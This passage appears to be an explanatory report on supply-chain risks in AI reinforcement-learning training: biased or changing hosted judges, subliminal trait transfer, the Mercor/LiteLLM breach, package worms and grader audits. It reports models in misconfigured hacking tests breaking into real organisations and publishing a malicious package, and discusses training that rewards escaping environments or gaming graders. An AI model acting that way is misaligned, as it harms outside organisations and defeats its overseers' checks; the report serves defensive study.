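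The risk is greater when a developer's training examples and grader come from the same source. Suppose a contractor secretly writes its example solutions with a GPT model, and the developer then measures progress with a hosted GPT judge. The judge will probably score the model too high, and the developer will have no reason to suspect it. Mixing in examples from other sources reduces this bias only gradually. Li and colleagues found that it rose with the share of one teacher model's answers in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

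The judges mostly couldn't recognise their own students' writing when asked, but a small text classifier sorted answers by student with 82.4 percent accuracy. The judges seem to respond in large part to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. In a separate test on human-labelled answers, changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

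### Traits that travel through scores

A grader can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025, in experiments where one model learned from another model's text. In the usual design, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) follows, researchers train a teacher model to show a preference for a certain animal and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter the sequences and train a student model on them. The student then shows a stronger preference for the animal than a control student does, although the sequences contain only numbers.

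Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether graders can do this too, even though they don't write the training text. They used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one as a neutral student and one as a judge instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers scored each sequence by how much the animal instruction raised its probability under the judge. They marked the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then trained one copy of the student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

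The first copy rated lions higher than the second copy did on 96 percent of the test questions, and cats higher on 82 percent. For pandas the figure was 52 percent, about what chance would give. According to the paper's summary, the effect can grow over repeated rounds of training. It grew with supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, the effect was much larger for cats and lions, but it shrank in the second round.

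This method requires the judge's internal probabilities, but a hosted judge more often replies in words. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the same judge to state which of two sequences it preferred, the first copy came out ahead on 0 percent of questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas, which is the wrong direction. With a judge that was given the instruction and also had the preference trained into its weights, the figures were 84 percent for lions but 2 percent for cats. The study therefore gives good evidence for a channel through probabilities, but its results for written verdicts are erratic.

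*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) moved the experiment to GRPO. The student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers in groups of eight attempts. A judge model scored each list by its log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the text is under the judge. The judge was the student's base model, modified to prefer one animal. A matched run started from the same weights and used a judge that preferred a different animal, so the researchers could compare the two students after 80 training steps.

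The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, kind of judge, kind of list and pair of animals. Two failed a check on whether the student could follow the format, and 17 of the other 46 showed the trait at a 5 percent false-discovery rate, a standard correction for running many tests. The effects in those 17 were small, with the relative odds of the two animals' names differing between the matched runs by roughly 2 to 18 percent. When the researchers sampled answers from the student, its choice of animal shifted in only two combinations, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

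The study also explains why the trait so often fails to arrive. For the first training step, the difference between the two students is approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c$ is one attempt, and $d(c)$ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges would give that attempt. The term $k(c)$ measures how much making the attempt more probable moves the student towards the first animal. For example, a judge with a preference for elephants may give slightly higher scores to nonsense words that share letters with "elephant". The products add up if those words also move the student towards elephants; otherwise the sum stays near zero.

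A direct test supported this account. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges and kept everything else. The models changed as much as before, but the trait no longer transferred.

Judges from the other model family also had quirks, but on different strings. None of the 46 combinations with these judges met the test for transfer. Neither did any of the 16 combinations with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, some of which came from the student's own family. For anyone buying a grader, a match between judge and student is the most important condition. A hosted judge from another company will usually be larger than these and built on a different base model, so it is unlikely to transmit this effect. The danger is greater for a developer that starts with an open-weight model and uses the same model as its judge.

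Kim and Choi repeated the work with less harmless traits, using judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers to score the same kinds of meaningless lists. At the end of training, 6 of 12 combinations showed transfer, although in two of them the student had moved away from the judge's preference. Some of the Qwen students also described themselves as ruder or harsher, but their estimated choices between the two descriptions moved with the judge by at most one percentage point. Because the models were small and the lists meaningless, the result is better evidence that a judge can transfer traits this way than that such transfer matters in a commercial training run.

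### When the judge changes during a run

A judge model's biases do less damage if they stay the same, because the developer can measure them once and correct for them. With a hosted judge, the owner can replace the model behind the API, change its hidden instructions or adjust how long it reasons, all without any change to the developer's own software.

In the invented example below, a hosted judge marks four answers out of 10. Its owner then updates it in one of two ways.

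| Attempt | Old mark | Advantage | Stricter version | Advantage | Version that likes length | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 8 | +1.63 | 7 | +1.63 | 6 | 0 |
| Long and partly right | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | +1.63 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.82 | 4 | −0.82 | 5 | −0.82 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.82 | 4 | −0.82 | 5 | −0.82 |

The stricter version scores every answer one point lower. The average drops from 6 to 5, which an engineer watching the run would probably notice, but the model still learns the same thing as before. The version that favors longer answers keeps the average at 6, so a chart of mean scores doesn't show the change, but training now reinforces the long, partly right answer instead of the short, right one.

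Strictness does matter if the developer converts marks to passes and fails. With a pass mark of 6, the old judge passes the first two answers, and each gets an advantage of +1. The stricter judge passes only the first, so the second answer's advantage falls to −0.58. In either case, the developer can no longer compare the model's scores from before and after the update, which makes it harder to choose the best saved copy.

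Li and colleagues had a small version of this problem. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available when they tested the effect of rewriting answers, so they used Gemini 2.0 as the judge. Before any rewriting, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5 percent in that test, compared with 23.6 or 27.9 percent in the main experiment. Other parts of the set-up may also have differed, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. A developer that loses access to a judge faces the same uncertainty, since it can't run the old one again to compare.

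When a company announces a model's retirement in advance, the resulting failure is at least visible. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) summarises one such retirement from OpenAI's published schedule. OpenAI gave six months' notice, and after the deadline, requests to these models return an error instead of switching automatically to a successor. The shutdown includes any fine-tuned versions that customers had made. It also includes dated snapshots, which a careful developer would have chosen because they are supposed to stay fixed.

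Six months is enough to finish most training runs, but a developer that wants to score next year's model by the same standard as this year's may need longer. The replacement models also don't support all the old settings. For example, the recommended successors to GPT-5's smaller versions lack its "minimal" reasoning level, so a developer that used this level for quick grading has to choose another and check how the change affects scores.

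Price is a smaller problem. OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token and 2.5 times as much per output token. One pass through DeepSeek's maths questions required 9.2 million scores. If each score took 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the total cost at the prices TecAdmin gives would rise from about $6,400 to $23,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

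### What the owner can see, and what it might do

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude without permission to improve their own models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. Anthropic alleged that the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and said some of them were rubric-based grading tasks "that made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

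Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were for grading. Others included reasoning tasks and rewriting answers to politically sensitive questions. Even if every exchange had produced a score, the scores would cover only about 2,300 tasks at 64 attempts each, under 2 percent of the number used in DeepSeek's 2024 maths run. That is too few scores for a large run, but it could be enough to help train a reward model that DeepSeek would then run itself.

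The allegation comes from Anthropic, a competitor that also cites the episode in support of export controls it favours. Its announcement lists the kinds of evidence behind the claims, such as IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies, but doesn't include the underlying records. The allegation is most believable as a description of what Anthropic can see in its own traffic.

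Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also claims to have detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A legitimate customer that sends its attempts to a hosted judge would be at least as visible to the provider, since it doesn't hide who it is.

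Anthropic says that it is developing safeguards to make its models' output less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. But illicit distillation is hard to tell apart from legitimate use. Anthropic's list of warning signs includes huge volume, highly repetitive prompts and a focus on a few capabilities, and ordinary RL grading has all of these because the training software sends the same rubric over and over. A provider that mistook a paying customer for a distiller could close the account or, in principle, return worse scores. There is no evidence here that any provider has deliberately degraded scores.

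The closest thing to a documented countermeasure is a decoy-tool feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published readable source code in an npm package. The developer alex000kim described a setting in the code that makes Claude Code signal Anthropic's server to add "fake tools" to its requests. Anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model would also capture descriptions of tools that don't exist, and the model might learn to call them.

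The code shows that Anthropic had built a setting to silently alter sessions so that recordings of them would be worse training data, and that it applied only when someone used the command-line program with Anthropic's own service. The code doesn't show what the server did with the request, how often Anthropic switched the setting on, or whether it ever spoiled anyone's training data. alex000kim inferred the server's part from the program's code, and thought a determined copier could get around the setting in about an hour. Requests through another cloud provider or the software development kit didn't trigger it, so there is no sign that it affected anyone using Claude as a grader.

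### Losing access

Commercial terms for leading models commonly forbid customers from using the output to build a competing model. Scores from a grader model are also output, and Anthropic lists grading among the capabilities that DeepSeek allegedly extracted in breach of Anthropic's terms. A hospital that uses a hosted judge to train a model for sorting referrals probably faces little risk from such a clause, but a company that trains a general-purpose assistant on scores from a rival's model would probably need a special agreement.

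Some developers can't open an account with the grader's provider. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says resellers provide access through networks of fraudulent accounts, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and opened new ones as Anthropic closed old ones. A developer that buys grading this way depends on an additional supplier, which may disappear at any moment. It also has to trust the reseller's claim about which model produced the scores.

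A supplier can end a legitimate contract because of something the customer's staff had no part in. Cursor, the code-editor company that trained its own Composer model, had been paying for OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX acquired it in August 2026. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end the contract on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited a clause that gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

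The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new deal. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the product, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the newest ones, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic says the protections remain vague.

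The dispute concerned models that Cursor offered to programmers inside its editor, and none of these accounts mentions grading. But a developer that depended on the same contract for a judge would have had 76 days' notice, then 20 days without knowing how long the extension would last. In August, it would have had to decide whether to start a long run. Switching judges during the run would have changed the scoring standard, as in the example with the four answers, so the developer would have needed to score a large sample with both judges while it still had the old one.

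### Running an open-weight judge instead

A developer can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, although some open-weight licences also restrict what users may do with the output. Nobody else can change the developer's copy, so the developer can use it years later to score a new model by the same standard. The developer can also retrain the judge to fix a flaw, as Zhao and colleagues did when they trained judges to reject empty answers, or average its weights with another model's to remove a backdoor.

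A developer that downloads a reward model also takes on some of the base model's values, whatever preference data went into the later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared open reward models built on different bases. Those built on Llama tended to rank words about agency (acting and achieving) higher, while those built on Gemma leaned towards communion (connection with others). The researchers found the same leanings in the underlying models, before anyone had trained them to score answers.

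Accuracy is the main argument for hosted judges. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 97 and 95 percent of the criteria correctly. The best open-weight judge, GPT-oss-120B, managed 91 percent, and no other open-weight judge exceeded 79 percent. But on the simpler instruction tests, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5 both scored 91 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84. All these models date from 2025, so the exact gaps are out of date. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may also still be fooled by a model that is searching for its weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues' repaired 7-billion-parameter judge was much harder to fool with empty answers than the hosted models they tested.

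For a long run, a local judge from a different family than the model in training seems the better default. It avoids the combination in which Kim and Choi found traits passing through scores, and no outside company can stop the run. A developer whose tasks are too hard for any open judge could still send a sample of attempts to a hosted judge and use its scores to look for errors in the local judge's scores. The hosted judge's owner would then see a few thousand attempts instead of millions, and losing access would interrupt the checking but not the training. Panels of hosted judges are harder to justify, because a panel reduces the effect of each judge's bias but shows every attempt to several competitors.

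## Leaks, compromised software and unsafe test environments

In late March 2026, an intruder copied data from Mercor, whose experts write tasks and rubrics for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other AI developers. The intruder got in through LiteLLM, a free program that Mercor had installed. Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM through a security scanner that its makers used. Even a developer that vetted Mercor thoroughly might not have asked about a scanner two suppliers further back.

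### How the attack reached Mercor

LiteLLM is an API gateway for hundreds of hosted models, with 97 million downloads a month according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The attack began with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), present the first two steps below as their current understanding, not as proven.

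1. Attackers tampered with Trivy. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and packages each new release, ran Trivy automatically without fixing which version to use, and so picked up the tampered one.
2. All the steps of the build shared one environment, where LiteLLM kept permanent passwords for publishing its releases. The tampered scanner could read them.
3. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.
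4. On computers that installed these versions, hidden code searched for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it sent them to a server whose address looked like LiteLLM's own.
5. Mercor used LiteLLM, and Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems.

The attackers uploaded malicious packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who read the source would have found nothing wrong. People who ran LiteLLM's official container were safe because it pins its dependencies to specific versions. Others may have installed a malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, because another program, such as an AI agent framework, downloaded it as a dependency.

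Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, says that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC, which would be about three hours. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, and this longer window is the sensible one for a company checking its exposure. At 97 million downloads a month, the package averages about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 400,000 in three hours. Many of those would have been requests for older versions, but the figures make it easy to believe Mercor's statement that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

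LiteLLM's own timestamp for the malicious release is 24 March, and Mercor dates the intrusion from 24 to 30 March, so the release date of 27 March given by The Next Web and the first lawsuit against Mercor is almost certainly wrong. Mercor says that it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had access for up to six days. An extortion group announced the theft on 30 March, the last of those days.

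### What the attackers took

That group, Lapsus$, claimed on 30 March to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a copy. Researchers attribute the attack on LiteLLM to a different group, TeamPCP, which they think had recently begun to work with Lapsus$. It isn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data. According to Nolan, the samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's internal data, but they don't establish that it had four terabytes.

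The lawsuits contain a more detailed breakdown. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents people suing Mercor, describes one of these lawsuits. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) published the results of its own investigation, conducted with help from outside forensic firms.

| | Claims by Lapsus$, plaintiffs or unconfirmed reports | Mercor's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Total stolen | About 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data; no amount given |
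| Experts and applicants | 211 gigabytes of records and 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents, affecting over 40,000 people | Sensitive information affected for "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Software | 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data | No statement |
| Customers | Datasets and details of secret AI projects | Impact "very limited" |
| Mercor's employees | No separate claim | No data affected |

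The two accounts of the experts' data conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people are 0.8 percent of five million, which a company could describe as a very limited subset. It is much harder to establish what happened to the customers' data, because Mercor has told each customer its findings privately and the public has only the summary.

Mercor's reassurance relies on many customers running their projects on their own platforms, so that Mercor never holds the material. That is a good reason to expect a limited loss, but it doesn't apply to every customer, and even those it applies to may have had material exposed through screenshots. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the lawsuits describe screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed data. A screenshot taken while a contractor was grading answers on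 a developer's platform would copy the developer's task into Mercor's systems. Mercor calls the claims in the lawsuits speculative and strongly disputes them.

The security company Halborn (2026) writes that the stolen data revealed how Anthropic names its tools, and that outsiders used this to access Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding because of its hacking ability. Neither claim appears in Mercor's account. If Halborn is right, even mundane internal details held by a supplier can help outsiders get into the developer's systems, but the claim needs better evidence than a company blog.

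### How customers reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, describes the pause as indefinite. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Other AI developers were reconsidering their work with Mercor. The Next Web reported that Google was thought to be assessing the damage and that Anthropic had not commented publicly.

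Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended its relationship with Mercor altogether. But Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". Both can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Either way, Mercor evidently kept most of its business after the breach. Kannegieter cites a report that its annualized revenue had recently reached $1 billion, and by June that figure had doubled.

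Contractors sued almost immediately, filing the first class action on 1 April and at least six more by 23 April. Most of the allegations concern personal data, but some plaintiffs allege that Mercor trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor's experts draw on their professional experience to write tasks, and one of them could paste in a former employer's document. A developer that bought such a task would have another company's confidential text in its training data, and might not know it before a lawsuit is filed.

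### Why tasks and rubrics are worth stealing

Part of the value is the cost of the work. According to Kannegieter, Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so the alleged price for the whole collection was less than one day's wages. But theft avoids only part of the cost of training. A thousand tasks cost at most about $2 million at the usual prices, and a thief would still have to pay for the computation to train with them, which Mechanize estimates at about $2.4 million.

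Developers who get training tasks free may benefit more from knowing which tasks work than from the money they save. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating attempts took more than 70 percent of RL training time, and every attempt at a broken task is wasted. A collection that a leading developer has already bought, tested and repaired spares the next user much of that waste. ChinaTalk argues that this is especially valuable to Chinese developers, because generating attempts depends heavily on fast memory and Chinese chips are short of it.

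Rubrics and task lists also reveal a developer's plans. Suppose a developer orders 3,000 protein-design tasks, with a rubric that gives most of its marks for proposing an experiment a laboratory could run in a week. A rival that sees the order learns what the next model is for and how the developer defines success, perhaps months before the release. The Next Web distinguishes datasets, which competitors can recreate, from the methods behind them, such as the criteria for selecting data and the instructions to labellers, which are harder to work out from outside.

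A leak can also spoil the environment for its original owner. Hidden tests and reference answers are useful only while they stay secret. If they end up on a public website, a later model may read them during pretraining, and a model with internet access may look them up. The developer would then see high scores without knowing whether the model had learned the skill or already had the answers. Someone who has the grader's code can also search it for loopholes without training a model, and an attacker could use any they find to write example solutions that teach a model to cheat.

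ChinaTalk points out that a stolen environment is valuable only if its difficulty suits the model being trained. Tasks made for the strongest model could be nearly useless to a developer whose model is a year behind, because every attempt would fail. Tasks also lose value over time, because newer models can already do them or write similar ones themselves. Much of what Lapsus$ offered in March 2026 is probably out of date.

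### The same goods for sale

Rivals can buy most of this material instead of stealing it. In November 2026, ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies that supply training data, in some cases including RL environments, to Chinese AI developers. According to data ChinaTalk obtained, Mercor has sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes and SemiAnalysis have linked Surge AI to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and AfterQuery reportedly earns half of its $100 million annual revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor depends on Chinese customers much less. Forbes puts their share of its revenue at 2 percent for the second quarter of 2026, which is at most about $12 million, because Mercor's revenue for the whole first half of the year was $614 million.

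These sales appear to be mostly legal. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the Forbes investigation, notes that the United States strictly limits exports of advanced chips but has no serious restrictions on training data. Many of the sales involve off-the-shelf datasets, which the seller never promised to sell to only one customer.

Paying for exclusivity helps only partly. A supplier that may not resell its replica of PowerPoint can build another, and the second will be better because its engineers remember which buttons broke and which rubric items the first customer's model learned to exploit. Surge AI advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". A customer can't easily prevent this reuse of experience without barring the supplier's staff from working in the same field for anyone else, and few suppliers could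 afford to accept that.

Lawful sales almost certainly spread more training material than theft does. The largest Chinese labs spend an estimated $500 million a year with American data companies, and even a tenth of that would be fifty times the alleged price of Mercor's stolen data. Sold material also comes with documentation and support. Theft is worse in that it can expose things no supplier would openly sell, such as a customer's unreleased plans, several customers' orders side by side, or the passwords to their systems. It also leaves no invoice to show who has what.

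Commentators disagree about whether anyone should stop the sales. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American policymakers could stop them under existing law. ChinaTalk takes the concern seriously but considers the business relationships more complicated than the slogan that American companies are arming China. Its most persuasive worry is that tasks teaching a model to find software flaws also help it to attack software, and that tasks in gene synthesis could help with biological weapons. The case for export controls is much weaker for tasks such as making slide decks.

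Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have also criticised Mercor's Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive rejects the accusation that the company helps anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics would gain if American developers left Mercor, so their complaint is better evidence of what those developers fear than of what Mercor did.

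### When a rival buys into the supplier

OpenAI phased out its work with Scale AI after Meta invested in the company in 2025, Fortune reported, although nobody had stolen or resold anything. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor even after an intruder took data in the Mercor breach.

This apparent inconsistency has a reasonable explanation. A breach ends once the supplier has shut the intruder out, and the supplier then has a strong reason to improve its security. Mercor says it has since audited its outside software, begun changing its passwords and keys regularly, and hired specialists to monitor its systems around the clock. A rival's stake in the supplier, however, is lasting, and no security product removes the rival's interest in what the supplier knows. Even with strict internal barriers, the customer has to rely on the promise of a company that its competitor partly owns.

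Convenience probably also played a part. Customers that left Scale could go to Mercor, Surge or Turing. Developers that had moved much of their expert work to Mercor would have found it harder to move again during a training run. Meta, the one customer known to have stopped, also had a stake in another supplier.

When a developer leaves a supplier, the supplier's staff still know what they learned from its projects. Scale's staff, for example, had already seen years of OpenAI's orders when OpenAI left. A developer can limit this exposure in advance by splitting a sensitive project between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole plan, but each additional supplier is another company that an intruder can break into.

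### Packages that spread by themselves

The attackers who reached LiteLLM used one compromised project to get the credentials for another. A package worm does this automatically. When a programmer installs an infected package, the code inside it looks for the programmer's credentials for publishing software. It then uses them to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages, and anyone who installs those may pass the infection on. If each infected programmer infects three more, a single infection leads to 243 new ones in the fifth round.

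Worms of this kind spread through the public registries in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed that two of its employees' devices were affected. The damage depends more on what the affected devices can access than on how many there are. A laptop that can publish software or change training code matters far more than a hundred that can't. LiteLLM, for example, lost control of its releases because one tampered tool could read one set of passwords.

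RL training gives such attacks many chances. The training software may start a fresh container for each attempt, and some containers download packages as they start or let the model do so. If a run starts 10,000 containers an hour and each installs the newest version of a popular package, a malicious version that stays available for 40 minutes would get into roughly 6,700 of them. In a well-designed system, those containers hold no valuable passwords and can't reach anything important, so the attacker may gain little from them. The machines that coordinate the run are a more valuable target.

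An API gateway such as LiteLLM is among the most sensitive of these parts. When it connects the training software to a hosted grader, the attempts, rubrics and scores all pass through it. Malicious code there could copy them. It could also change scores before they reach the training software, which would give an outsider the same power as a dishonest grader owner, without the real owner knowing. None of the accounts of the LiteLLM attack describes altered responses, and the malware was apparently built to steal credentials. But the attackers briefly controlled code that they could have used to tamper with training, and a developer that checked only for stolen credentials afterwards wouldn't have noticed the tampering.

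This kind of tampering would be fairly easy to miss in the logs. The gateway would receive a 2 from the judge and pass on a 9, and the training software would record the 9. To find the difference, a developer would have to compare its own records with the judge owner's, or resend some attempts to the judge by another route.

### Environments that weren't isolated

Outside software can get into a developer's systems, but an environment can also fail by letting a model reach systems outside it. This matters most in tests of hacking ability, where the developer asks a model to break into a simulated network and relies on that network having no path to the real internet.

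In 2026, a misconfiguration at Irregular, a security company that runs such tests for AI developers, meant that test environments were not isolated as intended. This led to incidents at several of its customers. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 had made for PyPI ran on 15 systems. In this case, the AI developer's own model created a supply-chain problem for the people who installed the package.

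The size of the review helps to explain why nobody caught the problem sooner. If 10 of the 141,000 runs had reached a real system, someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had a 93 percent chance of seeing none of the 10. Even a reader who came across one might have passed over it, because a hacking test is supposed to produce transcripts of a model breaking into a server, and only someone who recognised the server's address as real would see a reason for alarm.

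Several developers used the same supplier for their tests, so one mistake affected all of them, as it would with a shared grader. Each developer could reasonably assume that a specialist security company had isolated the tests correctly. OpenAI had a separate problem, a flaw in its package-registry software, which shows that isolation can also fail because of a defect in the developer's own systems.

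All of the Irregular incidents happened in evaluations, where the models' weights were not being updated. The models therefore learned nothing from the incidents, and the harm fell on the organisations whose systems the models entered. How much of the lesson applies to training is therefore debatable.

There are good reasons to expect less trouble in training than in evaluations of hacking ability. Those evaluations deliberately ask for the most dangerous behaviour a model can produce, sometimes with its usual safeguards switched off. Most purchased training environments ask a model to repair code, fill in a spreadsheet or find a flat to rent, tasks that give it little reason to attack anyone even if the network is open. A developer may also control the network around its own training machines more strictly than the network around a test that another company hosts.

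But the same fault, a connection left open that everyone downstream believed was closed, can occur in any container or sandbox that a developer buys or rents, whether for evaluation or training. Developers also train models on security tasks, in environments that closely resemble the ones that failed. Training involves far more attempts than evaluation, so a very rare accident has many more chances to occur and each attempt gets less human attention. One pass through the questions in DeepSeek's 2024 maths run took about 65 times as many attempts as Anthropic reviewed.

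The consequences in training could also last longer. Suppose a coding environment has an open internet connection that its supplier doesn't know about, and the only attempt that passes the tests used it to find the finished repair on a public website. Training then strongly rewards the model for looking for a way out of its environment. In a hacking task, it could reward the model for attacking a real machine. After an evaluation, the developer can close the connection and apologise to the organisation concerned, but after a training run it would also have to work out whether the model had learned this behaviour. It might have no record of which attempts went outside the environment.

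The lesson about isolation therefore still applies almost completely, but the likely harm depends on the task. For spreadsheets and slide decks, the main risk of an open connection is that the model cheats. For security tasks, a developer has reason to check a supplier's assurance that the environment is closed, testing it from its own side of the network before the first attempt.

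## Testing graders, environments and tools before and during training

A developer that receives 1,000 coding tasks gets containers, prompts, tests and reference fixes. It can learn a good deal about them before training starts and more during the run. It can learn a few things only by training again without the tasks.

### Origin and integrity

The easiest protection is to fix exactly which files the training software may use. Pinning a version means specifying, say, version 2.4.1 of a package instead of the newest one. A version number doesn't guarantee what a file contains, so a careful developer also records a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing one character in the file produces a different hash, and the software can refuse to run anything that doesn't match. This protects the developer from changes made after it approved the file, but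 if the file was already bad, the software will keep using the bad version.

A digital signature can show who made a file, which a hash can't. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the file is correct or benign, because a careless supplier can sign tests that accept broken code and a hostile one can sign its own backdoor. Anyone who steals the key can also sign any file. In the LiteLLM attack, a tampered scanner could read the passwords for publishing releases, and it could also have read any signing key stored beside them.

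A reproducible build would have helped more in that case. Someone other than the maker builds the package again from the public source code and compares its hash with that of the published package. The malicious versions of LiteLLM contained code that the public source didn't, so the hashes would have differed. To do this with a commercial environment, a developer would have to negotiate access to the supplier's source code and build instructions.

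A bill of materials lists everything inside a product. For an environment, it could include the packages in the container, the contractor who wrote each task, and any model that helped to write it. With such lists, a developer could have searched for LiteLLM within minutes of hearing about the attack, including copies that came in through a supplier's supplier. But the lists rely on the honesty of the people who fill them in, and a contractor who secretly uses a rival's model won't declare it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed files, bills of materials, dependency scanning, reproducible builds and sandboxing against an attacker in the supply chain, but their survey doesn't measure how often these defences work.

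None of this helps much with a hosted grader, because the developer never receives a file. The nearest substitute is to keep a few hundred old attempts with their scores, send the attempts to the grader every day, and compare each new score with the old one, because the average can stay the same even when individual scores change.

### Can anyone solve the tasks?

In a blind solve, someone attempts a task without seeing the reference answer or the grader. If a good solution passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one solution that its author didn't write. If a good solution fails, the tests are probably too strict or the prompt leaves something out. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible unless another annotator has solved it blind.

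Blind solves by people are slow, so developers also use the model's own pass rate, often requiring at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This test can reject good tasks by chance. If the model solves a good task 2 percent of the time, there is a 27 percent chance that it will fail all 64 attempts ($0.98^{64} \approx 0.27$) and the buyer will reject the task. With 128 attempts, the chance is 7.5 percent. A single success may also be a cheat, so somebody should read it before accepting the task.

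### Giving the grader answers with known scores

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a simple way to test a grader. The researchers altered the correct actions for a task, making some changes that they knew would keep the result valid and others that they knew would make it invalid. They then submitted the altered versions to the grader, which should accept the valid ones and reject the rest.

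*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied a similar method to 40 tasks with scientific outputs, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan damaged the reference outputs in 780 ways, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with invalid values, and ran each damaged version through the task's grader. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a file whose main results were missing.

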